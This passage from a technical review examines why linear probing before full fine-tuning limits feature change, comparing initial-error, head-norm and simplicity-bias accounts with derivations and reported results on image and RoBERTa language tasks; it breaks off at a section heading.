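Ren and colleagues describe the bound as loose, partly because the proof replaces the residual at every later step with the initial one. If the residual shrank by 1% per step, the sum of its lengths would be at most 100 times the initial length, however long training lasted. After 10,000 steps, the bound would use 10,000 times the initial length. The proof also adds the sizes of the pushes on the features as if they all pointed the same way, when in practice many of them cancel. With a head of zeros, the features do not move at all on the first step, even though the residual is large.

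A more serious problem arises when comparing probes of different lengths. $C_2$ has to cover the size of the head, which Tomihari and Sato found grows during probing. A longer probe lowers the residual but may raise $c$, so the bound does not prove that longer probing reduces feature change. Ren and colleagues observe that the size of the head changes little during fine-tuning, but it can still differ between probes.

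The proof also assumes that the kernel stays fixed during fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues checked this by computing the kernel for 2,500 pairs of inputs, and found that it changed more slowly in a pretrained backbone than in a randomly initialized one. The assumption has less theoretical support. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) points out that existing results do not directly apply to a pretrained backbone with a new random head, and offers a theorem for sufficiently wide networks.

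### What longer probing does to the features

Longer probing also makes the direction of the updates steadier. A random head changes quickly when fine-tuning starts, so the same error soon pushes the features in a different direction. In a small network adapted to handwritten digits, the head changed a lot at the start of fine-tuning without probing, but changed little when fine-tuning followed 1,024 epochs (passes through the training data) of probing.

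Proposition 2 describes how the features change in a linear network trained with squared error. Ren and colleagues replace the training dynamics with their first-order approximation, then ask what happens as the starting predictions get worse. Suppose the predictions on the training set start at $s$ times the correct labels, where $s = 1$ is a perfect probe and $s = 0$ is a head with no useful information. In this approximation,

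$$\|\phi_T - \phi_0\|^2 \propto (1-s)^2, \qquad \phi_T^\top\phi_0 - \|\phi_0\|^2 \propto s(1-s)$$

on average over inputs. The distance the features move grows steadily as the probe gets worse. The dot product between the old and new features rises and then falls, with its peak at $s = 1/2$. This is because the residual, $1-s$, determines how much the features move, while $s$ reflects how well the head is already aligned with them. Features stretch along their old direction only if there is both an error to correct and a head that points the right way.

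The length of the features also rises and then falls, peaking at some $s$ between 0 and 1/2. So a slightly unfinished probe stretches the features without turning them much. Ren and colleagues consider this desirable because it can separate overlapping classes while keeping their arrangement. With a poor head, the features also turn and can end up quite different from the pretrained ones. The theory doesn't clearly predict how the cosine similarity changes, but in experiments it usually falls as the starting error grows.

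The derivation varies the starting predictions but holds the kernel fixed, although the kernel contains the squared length of the head. This affects whether the dot product rises and then falls. In the exact solution of the two-input example from the previous section, starting heads of 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 lead to a final training-axis feature of 0.90, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.60. The distance from the pretrained value of 0.60 shrinks as predicted, but the dot product also shrinks steadily instead of peaking in the middle. A peak can appear when the random part of the head is large. One example is a model with two features and a single training input, whose features have length 1 and whose label is 1. With an added random head component of length 2 at right angles to those features, the final dot product is 1.02 for $s = 0$, 1.05 for $s = 0.5$ and 1 for $s = 1$. On real networks, Ren and colleagues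 found the rise and fall in many settings, but it was sometimes hard to see with backbones pretrained without labels.

### How long to probe

Ren and colleagues tested how long it is best to probe before fine-tuning the whole network. They tried lengths from 0 to 200 epochs, roughly doubling each time, for image classification, image segmentation and predicting molecular properties. The probe's training accuracy had roughly leveled off by 200 epochs.

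One of their tasks was STL10, the image set that Kumar and colleagues used as an OOD test for networks trained on CIFAR-10. In this experiment, the networks were trained on STL10's own 5,000 labeled images, so its test images are ID.

Test scores in percent after full fine-tuning, from Ren and colleagues, who chose the best probing length by validation accuracy:

| Task and pretraining | Training accuracy of the 200-epoch probe | No probing | 200 epochs | Best length | 200 epochs, smoothed labels |
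|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10, ImageNet with labels | 96.3 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| STL10, ImageNet with MoCo | 91.9 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| STL10, CIFAR-10 | 75.2 | 86.8 | 84.8 | 87.7 | 85.9 |
| Flowers, ImageNet with labels | 85.8 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 92.3 | 92.7 |
| Flowers, ImageNet with MoCo | 59.7 | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 | 86.9 |
| Flowers, CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 | 42.3 |
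| CIFAR-100, ImageNet with labels | 62.7 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet with MoCo | 56.4 | 80.4 | 83.7 | 83.8 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 11.7 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Tox21 (toxicity of molecules) | 79.1 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 83.9 |

The best probing length beat both no probing and 200 epochs of probing on every row. This is partly expected, because Ren and colleagues picked the best of about ten lengths, including those two. The margin over the better of the two was less than a point on seven rows and two or three points on the other three. Comparing no probing with 200 epochs is more informative. Probing for 200 epochs helped on four rows, including all three with MoCo backbones, and hurt on six.

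Ren and colleagues attribute the harm on STL10 with CIFAR-10 pretraining to too little energy, meaning that the pretrained features were poor and needed to change more than the converged probe allowed. This cannot explain every case. On Flowers with the same kind of pretraining, long probing reduced performance by 17 points, even though the probe got only 7% of its training examples right. Its residual must have been close to that of a random head, which left plenty of error to correct. Something else about the probed head must have caused the drop, such as its size or the direction in which it pushed the features.

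### Smoothed labels and a larger head

Label smoothing changes the residual without changing the length of the probe. It mixes 90% of the true label with 10% of a uniform distribution. With ten classes, a probe that fits these labels exactly gives the correct class a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. When fine-tuning returns to ordinary labels, which assign the correct class a probability of 1, a residual of length 0.095 remains, pointing toward the correct class.

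Ren and colleagues tried every combination of ordinary and smoothed labels on STL10, with one ResNet-50 pretrained by SimCLR, a method that uses no labels, and another pretrained with labels. Each cell gives SimCLR first:

| Labels for probing | Labels for fine-tuning | Squared feature distance | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 1.79 / 6.72 | 93.9 / 97.6 |
| Smoothed | Smoothed | 1.73 / 7.39 | 94.0 / 97.7 |
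| Smoothed | Ordinary | 1.84 / 9.28 | 94.3 / 97.9 |
| Ordinary | Smoothed | 3.04 / 13.88 | 93.2 / 97.0 |

Smoothing the labels only for probing raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Smoothing them only for fine-tuning lowered it by 0.5 to 0.7 points, because the probe was too confident and the residual pushed its predictions away from the correct class. The features moved more in both cases, so the amount of feature change alone does not determine accuracy. The differences are small, and smoothing also limits how large the head grows during probing, so this experiment does not fully isolate the residual's effect.

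A two-layer head gives similarly mixed results. It fits the training data better than a linear head, so it leaves a smaller residual. On DomainNet sketches, it reduced feature change in both the SimCLR and the supervised ResNet-50 backbones. Validation accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.8% with SimCLR but fell from 72.5% to 69.7% with the supervised backbone. Some tasks also benefit from discarding pretrained features. On DomainNet's quick line drawings, resetting the last three layers of the SimCLR backbone and training them as part of the head raised accuracy from 59.7% to 68.1%.

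### Exchanging heads and backbones

How far the features move does not show whether a head can still use them. Ren and colleagues tested this directly on handwritten digits. They pretrained a small network on all ten digits, then adapted it to rotated and cropped images of 0, 1 and 2, with 1,000 images of each. They ran this adaptation with seven probing lengths, combined each of the seven resulting heads with each of the seven backbones, and tested the 49 models without further training.

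Mismatched pairs of backbone and head were less accurate than original pairs. Backbones from the two shortest probing lengths worked badly with heads from the other runs, while backbones from longer probing were largely interchangeable. So with little or no probing, fine-tuning had rearranged the features enough that other heads no longer worked with them. This supports the claim that short and long probing lead to different kinds of feature change, but it doesn't show that the rearranged features were worse. Each backbone worked with its own head, and even a harmless rotation of the features would make the other heads fail.

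### Where the two accounts disagree

In both accounts, a better starting head means less feature change, but the accounts differ on how much change is best. Kumar and colleagues assume perfect features in their guarantee for LP-FT (Proposition 3.7), so the best amount of change is zero. Ren and colleagues assume that the features usually need some change, and conclude that neither a random head nor a fully converged one is ideal.

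In practice, the gap is narrower. Ren and colleagues say the 2022 method trains the head to full convergence, but Kumar and colleagues fitted most of their probes with a penalty on large weights and chose its strength by ID validation accuracy. On ImageNet, they probed for only five epochs. These probes left some error for fine-tuning to correct, and most were far from perfect on ID test data. The criticism therefore applies more to the 2022 theorem than to the experiments.

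The feature distances that Kumar and colleagues published in 2022 for five datasets also allow a rough check of whether more leftover error goes with more feature change. FMoW had the weakest probe (49.1% ID accuracy) and the largest feature change under LP-FT (0.0057 on ID images). But the pattern does not hold among the three datasets with the same kind of MoCo backbone and the same 20 epochs of fine-tuning. Living-17 had the most accurate probe of the three, yet its features moved the most, by 0.0011, compared with 0.0007 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0003 on Entity-30. This is weak evidence either way, because test accuracy is only a stand-in for the training residual and the learning rates may have differed.

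Ren and colleagues report only ID accuracy. Even on DomainNet, they trained and tested within one style of image. Their results show that a long probe can reduce ID accuracy, but not that stopping the probe early improves robustness. Extra feature change might help on ID data and hurt on shifted data, the tradeoff LP-FT was meant to avoid.

Some OOD results suggest that changing the features can help. On STL, for example, LP-FT beats LP. Kumar and colleagues also repeated the Living-17 comparison with an older MoCo backbone that was ten points less accurate on ImageNet. FT then beat LP on both ID data (96% to 92%) and OOD data (71% to 66%), reversing the usual OOD result. However, neither comparison varied how long the probe was trained.

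More recent theory also favors a middle course. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) find that smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let a network both reuse and refine its pretrained features, which improves generalization on tasks that need only some of those features. However, their result concerns the scale of the weights in different layers, not the training of the head.

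### A better head for language models

Linear probing often works badly on language models because features learned for predicting missing words may not separate the classes of a new task. In *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Makes a Good Classification Head*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2022) propose a different first stage. They train the head together with a small set of other parameters, such as the backbone's bias terms (BitFit) or small added matrices (LoRA). They then restore the original backbone, keep only the trained head, and fine-tune everything.

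They tested this method, EH-FT, on nine language tasks with RoBERTa-Large. The average score was 87.0 for FT, 86.7 for LP-FT and between 87.7 and 87.9 for the three versions of EH-FT. In the BitFit version, just over half of the gain over FT came from one task, CB, which has only 250 training examples and 57 validation examples. All these scores are on ID development sets, so they give no evidence about robustness.

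The results for LP-FT fit the initial-error account well. LP alone averaged only 65.8, and on RTE, a two-class task about whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 61.1%, not far above guessing. Much of the error therefore remained when fine-tuning began. As the account predicts, probing did little to protect the features. On RTE they moved 36.7 units under LP-FT and 42.5 under FT, a 14% reduction, whereas on Living-17 probing reduced the movement 17-fold.

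Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite case, keeping the extra parameters from the first stage instead of restoring the original backbone. The loss and accuracy then hardly changed during full fine-tuning, and the average score was slightly lower than with the backbone restored (87.80 against 87.86 for BitFit and 87.12 against 87.85 for LoRA). Restoring the backbone brings back some error because the head was trained on slightly different features. This may also explain why a longer first stage did no harm when the second stage's length was fixed, whereas Ren and colleagues found that long probing could hurt.

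One finding is harder to explain by initial error alone. Heads from EH-FT's first stage produced gradients about a hundred times larger than random heads did. On RTE, the backbone's weights moved faster than under FT for the first 1,000 steps but ended up closer to their pretrained values than under FT. Large initial gradients therefore need not lead to a large total change, perhaps because a trained head moves the weights in a more consistent direction. The residual can't account for gradients this large, because its length on a two-class example is about 0.71 for an undecided head and at most 1.41 for a confidently wrong one, a difference of only a factor of two. The head's weights are a likelier source of the difference.

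## The head-norm account: neural tangent kernel analysis

A larger head could produce the unusually large gradients in the EH-FT experiments, because the backbone's gradients scale with the head's weights. Tomihari and Sato argue that probing enlarges the head, and that a large head lets fine-tuning change the model's outputs a lot while changing its features only a little. They accept that a smaller residual also reduces feature change, and treat the head norm as a second cause.

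### The kernel and its two parts

The kernel in the initial-error account describes how a gradient step on one training example, $x_i$, moves the features of another input, $x$. The NTK of the whole network does the same for the scores. Let $G(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the scores $f(x)$ with respect to all the network's weights. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $\eta\, G(x_i)^\top\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the residual. To first order, the scores for $x$ then change by

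$$\Delta f(x) \approx \eta\,\Theta(x, x_i)\,\delta_i, \qquad \Theta(x,x_i) = G(x)\,G(x_i)^\top$$

With three classes, $\Theta(x,x_i)$ is a 3 × 3 matrix. If $x_i$ is a photograph of a sloth bear and $x$ one of a polar bear, large entries mean that correcting the network's prediction for the first strongly changes its scores for the second. The original theory concerned infinitely wide networks with random starting weights, for which the kernel stays constant during training. The empirical NTK is the same matrix calculated for a real network, here one with a pretrained backbone and whatever head it has when full fine-tuning begins.

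The network's weights fall into three groups, and their contributions to the kernel add up. The score for class $k$ depends on the head only through row $k$ of $V$, and its derivative with respect to that row is $\phi(x)$. The head's weights therefore contribute $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x_i)$ to each diagonal entry. The bias contributes 1 to each diagonal entry. The backbone affects the scores through the features, so its derivative is $VJ(x)$, where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the features. Together these give Tomihari and Sato's Proposition 1:

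$$\Theta(x,x_i) = \underbrace{\big(\phi(x)^\top\phi(x_i)+1\big)\,I}_{P} \;+\; \underbrace{V J(x)J(x_i)^\top V^\top}_{F}$$

Linear probing uses only $P$, which depends on the pretrained features and is the same before and after probing. Full fine-tuning uses both $P$ and $F$. $F$ contains the head twice, so a head ten times larger makes $F$ a hundred times larger. The change in the features, $\eta\,J(x)J(x_i)^\top V^\top\delta_i$, contains the head only once.

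### Why the head grows during probing

Cross-entropy loss falls as the model becomes more confident in a correct answer. In the bear example, the model gave the correct class a probability of 0.7. Doubling the head's weights and bias doubles the head's norm and every score. The prediction is still "bear", but its probability rises to 0.91 and the loss falls from 0.36 to 0.10.

Tomihari and Sato express this as a derivative. Let $v_k$ be row $k$ of the head and $\tau_{ki}$ its angle to the features of example $i$. Ignoring the bias,

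$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \|v_k\|} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_{ik}\,\|\phi(x_i)\|\cos\tau_{ki}$$

For the correct class, the residual $\delta_{ik}$ is positive, and the cosine becomes positive as the row turns toward the features. For the other classes, both are negative. Either way, their product is positive, so lengthening the row lowers the loss.

Tomihari and Sato give two reasons why probing enlarges the head more than FT does. First, FT can fit the training set almost perfectly by changing the backbone, which removes the residual and stops the head's growth, whereas probing usually leaves some residual. Second, probing trains only the head, so the head must change more to get the same result. If no linear head can classify every training example correctly, the head still stops growing eventually, because enlarging it also makes wrong answers more confident, and the added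 loss comes to balance the gains. Tomihari and Sato also penalized large weights when fitting their probes.

The optimizer settings also contributed to the difference. On CB, a three-class task with 225 training examples, the head's norm went from 0.95 to 24.8 under probing but only to 0.96 under FT. FT ran for about 150 steps with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.00005. Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so each weight could move by roughly 0.0075 in total. Even if all 2,304 weights in the head had grown by that much, the norm would have reached only about 1.3. The probe was fitted with a standard logistic regression solver, which has no such limit.

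### Why a larger head does not simply mean larger feature changes

The feature update contains the head $V$, so with the same residual and learning rate, a larger head changes the features more. Tomihari and Sato's argument holds only for feature change per unit of score change. A one-dimensional version, derived here from their equations, shows when the argument holds.

Let the network have one feature, one score and a head weight $v$. For a given learning rate and residual, one step changes the feature in proportion to $Kv$ and the score in proportion to $P + Kv^2$, where $K$ is the backbone's kernel. The feature change per unit of score change is

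$$R(v) = \frac{Kv}{P+Kv^2}$$

This ratio is zero when the head is zero, rises until $v = \sqrt{P/K}$, and then falls. When the head is small, most of the score change comes from the head's own learning, and enlarging the head makes the backbone change more. Past the peak, most of the score change comes from the backbone, and each unit of feature change has a larger effect on the score as the head grows, so the ratio is close to $1/v$.

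The norms of the kernel matrices on CB give crude estimates of $P$ and $F = Kv^2$. $P$ was 51.0, while $F$ was 13.9 with the random head and 7,250 with the probed one. One step with the probed head would change the features about 20 times as much and the scores about 112 times as much, so the ratio of feature change to score change falls from 0.23 to 0.04. By these estimates, the ratio peaks at a head norm of about 1.8. The random head's norm is below that peak, and a head would need a norm above 3.5 to give a lower ratio than the random head. The probed head's norm is well above 3.5.

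A better estimate uses the backbone's share of the score change, which Tomihari and Sato measured with the actual residuals. On CB, this share was 0.20 for FT and 1.00 for LP-FT. Dividing each share by the head norm gives 0.21 and 0.04, so the crude values were not misleading.

A lower ratio reduces the total feature change only if the scores don't have to change correspondingly more during fine-tuning. Suppose the head is fixed, the decision boundary is at a feature value of zero, and training continues until the score reaches 3. An example with feature 0.5 has a score of 0.5 if $v = 1$, so its feature must move by 2.5. If $v = 10$, its score is already 5, so its feature doesn't need to move. An example on the wrong side, with feature −0.2, must move by 3.2 if $v = 1$ and by 0.5 if $v = 10$. In both cases, the first 0.2 only takes it to the boundary, and a larger head can't reduce that part.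 A large head therefore reduces the feature change that only raises confidence, but not the change needed to correct mistakes.

The same arithmetic suggests how head size could affect robustness. If the head is ten times larger and the features move a tenth as far, fine-tuning changes the scores on OOD inputs by the same amount. But the larger head also makes the probe's original scores ten times larger, so that change flips fewer of its predictions. This preserves wrong predictions as well as right ones, so it would help when the probe already does well on OOD data, which is where LP-FT has shown its largest gains.

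### Measurements on RoBERTa

Tomihari and Sato used 13 text datasets, of which ten supplied training data and three served only as OOD tests. They trained for ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best validation performance. For nine of the training sets they reported both the head norm and the average distance the features moved. The last column divides the distance for FT by the distance for LP-FT:

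| Dataset | Training examples | Head norm after LP | Feature change, FT | Feature change, LP-FT | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | 498 | 0.0002 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| MRPC | 3,301 | 11.2 | 21.1 | 1.8 | 11.5 |
| BoolQ | 8,484 | 12.7 | 22.3 | 2.3 | 9.7 |
| RTE | 2,241 | 28.6 | 21.2 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| WiC | 5,400 | 32.1 | 20.8 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| CB | 225 | 33.5 | 21.1 | 11.5 | 1.8 |
| CoLA | 7,695 | 34.6 | 19.1 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
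| Amazon | 3,000 | 121 | 19.8 | 2.2 | 9.0 |
| SST-2 | 60,614 | 132 | 23.1 | 7.0 | 3.3 |

(The paper gives the CB norm as 24.8 in one table and 33.5 in another, perhaps because they come from different runs.)

Probing increased the head's norm at least 14-fold on every dataset except WSC, and the features then moved less during fine-tuning. On WSC, the features barely helped the probe predict the classes, so the weight penalty shrank the head nearly to zero, and the features moved almost as far as they did under FT. This pattern fits the head-norm account, but it also fits the initial-error account, because a useless probe leaves a large residual.

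Among the other eight datasets, larger head norms did not go with greater reductions in feature change. The two smallest heads, on MRPC and BoolQ, had the largest reductions, and the largest head, on SST-2, had one of the smallest. The datasets differ in size and difficulty, so this comparison cannot rule out an effect of head norm, but it suggests that other factors matter at least as much. Learning rates further complicate the comparison. On CB and Amazon, LP-FT used a learning rate ten times smaller than FT's. But on RTE, BoolQ and MRPC, the rates were equal and the features still moved 6 to 12 times less with LP-FT, so the effect does not require a smaller learning rate.

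The kernel measurements support the split more directly. On CB, RTE, BoolQ and WiC, the backbone's share of the score change was 20% to 22% with a random head and at least 99% with a probed one. However, the head's norm alone does not determine $F$. Based on the norm's growth, $F$ should have become about 1,600 times larger on RTE, but it became only about 300 times larger. On WiC, $F$ grew about three times as much as predicted. Probing changes the directions of the head's rows as well as their lengths, and $F$ depends on both.

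On the sentiment task, LP-FT moved the features by 2.3 on Amazon reviews, the training source, and by 1.9 to 2.5 on the three OOD sets. FT moved them by 19.4 on Amazon reviews and by 16.8 to 18.4 on the OOD sets. Tomihari and Sato write that LP-FT separated the classes better than FT on OOD data, as measured by Fisher's discriminant ratio, which compares the spread between classes with the spread within them. In their results, this is true of only one of the three sets, Dynasent (2.20 against 2.03). FT had the higher ratio on SemEval (1.49 against 1.45) and SST-5 (22.6 against 20.2), although LP-FT was more accurate on SST-5.

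Tomihari and Sato also prove that, for a linear backbone, LoRA has the same $P$ as full fine-tuning and approximately the same $F$ up to a constant factor. On most datasets, LoRA likewise changed features less after linear probing.

### Rescaling the head

In the most direct test of the account, Tomihari and Sato multiplied the head's norm by eight factors from 0.1 to 100 just before full fine-tuning. They did this for both random and probed heads on CB, RTE and the sentiment task. For both kinds of head, larger norms almost always led to smaller feature changes. At large norms, probed heads generally led to less feature change than random ones, except on CB. Tomihari and Sato suggest this exception may be due to CB's small size.

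The experiment measured only feature change. Some plots show features of OOD texts, such as those in SST-5, but none shows ID or OOD accuracy. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a large head reduces feature change, but it does not show whether this makes the model more robust.

The results for random heads are more informative because enlarging a probed head also changes its residuals. Right and wrong answers both become more confident, so the test can't separate the effect of head size from that of initial error. Enlarging a random head does not reduce the average error. On a balanced three-class task, it turns nearly even guesses into confident ones, which raises the average residual length from 0.82 to about 0.94. The initial-error account alone would then predict slightly more feature change, but there was less. The missing accuracy figures also limit this result, since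 features might move little in a run that failed to learn the task.

The near-steady decline does not match the one-dimensional formula, which has a peak. With the CB figures, the formula predicts that shrinking a random head to a tenth of its size would cut the ratio about eightfold. The optimizer may explain the mismatch. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size. Multiplying the head by ten multiplies the backbone's gradients by ten, and Adam largely cancels this increase. If the feature change per step is a constant $a$ and the head's own learning adds a constant $h$ to the score, the ratio becomes $a/(h+av)$, which falls steadily as $v$ grows. This simplified model agrees better with the experiment.

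### Size without fit

The two-input linear example from the feature-distortion account shows how an oversized head can cause errors on the unseen axis. The correct head is 1, so a starting head of 2 predicts 1.2 for the training example, whose label is 0.6. Fine-tuning lowers this prediction mainly by shrinking the backbone's entry for the training axis from 0.6 to 0.31, while the head falls only to 1.93. It doesn't shrink the entry for the unseen axis, so the prediction there is 1.55, nearly twice the true value of 0.8.

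A larger head increases feature change in this example. When the head starts at 10, it ends at 9.98, and the backbone's training-axis entry falls to 0.06, a change of 0.54 instead of 0.29. Each unit of feature change has more effect on the output when the head is larger, but the initial error here is also larger, and it grows proportionally faster with head size than that effect does.

With squared loss, the labels determine how large the head should be, and a head twice that size does not fit because its predictions are twice too large. In classification, multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not change which class scores highest. A probed head can therefore be very large and still classify correctly, and rescaling it after training (temperature scaling) would change only the model's confidence. The linear example shows that size helps only if the head already fits,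 and a random head of the same norm would magnify arbitrary predictions. It does not show that a large probed head harms a classifier.

### How far the first-order approximation holds

Tomihari and Sato derive their equations for a single gradient step on the whole training set, which they call one epoch. They list both this and the first-order approximation as limitations. Their experiments ran for ten epochs, in many small steps.

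The RTE figures allow a rough check of the approximation. The pretrained feature vectors point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, and the norm of $P$ was 47,000 for 250 examples and two classes. These values imply that each feature vector has a length of about 11.5. FT moved the features by 21.2, nearly twice that length, so a kernel calculated at the start is unlikely to describe all of training. LP-FT moved them by only 3.3, less than a third of that length, so the approximation is more plausible for LP-FT.

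Another check is kernel regression, which predicts what the model would learn if the kernel never changed. On CB, its test accuracy was 79.8% with the kernel from a random head and 86.3% with the kernel from a probed head. The actual accuracies were 81.4% for FT and 84.6% for LP-FT, so kernel regression ranked the two methods correctly. But the difference in kernel accuracy is only about four of the 57 test examples. On RTE, the probed kernel scored 51.2%, about the same as guessing, while LP-FT scored 76.8%. Part of that gap may come from the amount of data, since the RTE kernel used only 250 examples and fine-tuning used 2,241.

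More recent theory gives conditions under which a first-order approximation is reliable. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, which limits how far the weights can move. They then bound the difference between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation under squared loss. Without the penalty, the bound on how far the weights move keeps growing with training time, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues do not assume that ordinary fine-tuning stays close to linear.

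Their bound on the difference between the two models grows with the initial error and with the square of the outputs' sensitivity to the weights. Probing lowers the error but raises the sensitivity by enlarging the head. On CB, the norm of the whole kernel, a rough stand-in for the squared sensitivity, rose 112-fold. The bound therefore does not guarantee that LP-FT is closer to linear than FT, even though LP-FT's features move less. The bound is also only an upper limit, and it was derived for a different loss.

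*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* gives a stronger guarantee for very wide networks. It proves that a wide transformer stays close to its linear approximation around the pretrained weights, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. The proof covers regression with a learning rate that also shrinks with width. Neither theory varies the size of the head, so they test the method behind the head-norm account but not its main claim.

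### Head size and the reuse of pretrained features

Small feature changes do not guarantee that a network makes good use of its pretrained features. Anguita and colleagues studied this in diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate $d$ has its own backbone weight $w_d$ and head weight $v_d$, and the output is the sum of the products $v_d w_d x_d$. (Their networks have two such pathways with opposite signs, so the output can start at zero even when the weights do not.) After pretraining, they set every head weight to the same value, $\gamma$. Up to a constant, the kernel of this network is

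$$\Theta(x,x') = \sum_d \big(w_d^2 + \gamma^2\big)\,x_d\,x'_d$$

The two terms correspond to Tomihari and Sato's $P$ and $F$. Suppose pretraining left a weight of 1 on a useful coordinate and 0.1 on an unused one. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the kernel gives the useful coordinate about 50 times as much weight as the unused one. With $\gamma = 10$, it gives the useful coordinate only 1% more. Anguita and colleagues prove that, as $\gamma$ goes to infinity, fine-tuning ends at the same solution regardless of what pretraining learned. The features change very little relative to the scores, but the network no longer gives extra weight to the features that pretraining found.

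This result does not transfer directly to LP-FT. A probed head has large weights on features that help with the task and small weights on others, whereas in the theory every feature has the same head weight. In a deep network, $F$ also depends on the pretrained backbone through $J$, so a large head would not erase the influence of pretraining as completely.

Anguita and colleagues also tested head size on a real network, and they measured generalization, which the rescaling experiment on RoBERTa did not. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, multiplied its final layer by different factors, and fine-tuned it on the remaining two classes. Smaller heads generalized better when the number of training examples was intermediate. This counts against any general rule that a larger head is better, but it does not contradict the LP-FT results, because the experiment did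 not include linear probing or shifted test data.

Fine-tuning may behave differently when the network starts with a useful predictor, as in LP-FT. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, keep the pretrained predictor instead of resetting the output to zero. They find that fine-tuning favors the coordinates the predictor already uses, as long as their signs stay the same, but does not favor keeping their coefficients the same size. Suppose a task depends on $s$ of $d$ coordinates, and the starting predictor has the right signs on all but $m$ of them and uses no irrelevant ones. Without noise, on the order of $s + m\log d$ examples are then enough to recover the correct rule, because only those $m$ coordinates require a search through all $d$.

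In this analysis, a starting predictor helps by identifying the right features and the direction of their effects, and the size of its coefficients matters much less. But Declèves and colleagues assume that the two layers start with almost equal weights on each coordinate. Probing enlarges the head and leaves the backbone unchanged, so their theory does not establish what a large, well-fitted head contributes.

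## The simplicity-bias account

A head of the right size can still rely on the wrong features. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) argues that an adapted network's robustness depends on which features it relies on as well as how far those features move. For example, a network that recognizes bears by the forest behind them will fail to recognize a polar bear on sea ice.

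Trivedi and colleagues began with a wider comparison of LP, FT and LP-FT on three image tasks. LP-FT ranked best on average for ID accuracy, OOD accuracy and accuracy on artificially corrupted images. FT did better on images altered to fool the network, and LP-FT was not the best on most measures of calibration. Limiting feature change therefore does not improve everything, but these rankings are not specific evidence of simplicity bias. The evidence for simplicity bias comes mainly from an experiment with artificial images.

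### How the head steers the backbone

Because the residual $\delta$ reaches the features through the head $V$, the push on a single feature $j$ is

$$\sum_k V_{kj}\,\delta_k$$

If the head gives feature $j$ no weight for any class, this sum is zero. It is also zero if the weight is the same for every class, because the entries of the residual add up to zero. Trivedi and colleagues argue that if a probe reaches a low loss with a simple cue alone, the gradients during fine-tuning may never reach the harder features, and the network will keep relying on that cue.

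For example, suppose two features both predict a two-class label perfectly, but the easy one takes the values 5 and −5 and the hard one 1 and −1. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, logistic regression with a very small weight penalty approaches the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Here the weights are 5/26 and 1/26, so the easy feature supplies 96% of the score. At the first step of fine-tuning, the gradient on each feature is the residual times that feature's weight, so it is five times as large for the easy feature. A unit change in the easy feature also changes the score five times as much. If the backbone can change both features equally readily, 96% of the first change it makes to the score comes through the easy feature.

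Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that this preference is general. They rewrite the problem in coordinates that have the same variance in every direction. In these coordinates, the max-margin probe minimizes

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $v_k$ is the weight on direction $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the original features along it. A large weight costs little in a direction where the features vary a lot. Whitening, which equalizes the variances before probing, removes this advantage.

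They tested whitening on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. Whitening raised accuracy by 13.5 points on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. On MultiNLI, a language task in which negation words are the misleading cue, it made no significant difference, perhaps because negation is not a simple feature in this sense. They trained the probes on backbones already fine-tuned on each task and did no fine-tuning afterward. The experiment therefore shows that a linear probe can have its own simplicity bias, but it does not measure how much of that bias carries over to LP-FT.

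The gradient argument also has three weaknesses. The head's weights can change during fine-tuning, so a feature that starts with no weight can gain some as long as errors remain. Features share the backbone's layers, so a step that strengthens one usually changes others too. Leaving an ignored feature as it was after pretraining does no harm unless the feature needed improvement.

In Boursier and Flammarion's two-layer network, the feature learned fastest during fine-tuning can be one that pretraining left unused. The unit for that feature starts with very small hidden weights. When the output layer adapts much faster than the hidden layer, the unit's output weight grows large to compensate, which amplifies the gradient reaching the unit. The new feature then develops while the pretrained ones barely change. So knowing that pretraining left a feature unused is not enough to predict whether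 fine-tuning will develop it.

Head size could also matter. In the diagonal linear networks of Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, large starting weights in the head lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, while very small starting weights throughout the network lead to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the example above, the hard feature has a coefficient of 1/26 in the first solution and zero in the second. This suggests one way a large head could help keep harder features in use, although the theory assumes uniform head weights, which again limits the comparison with a probed head.

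### The dominoes experiment

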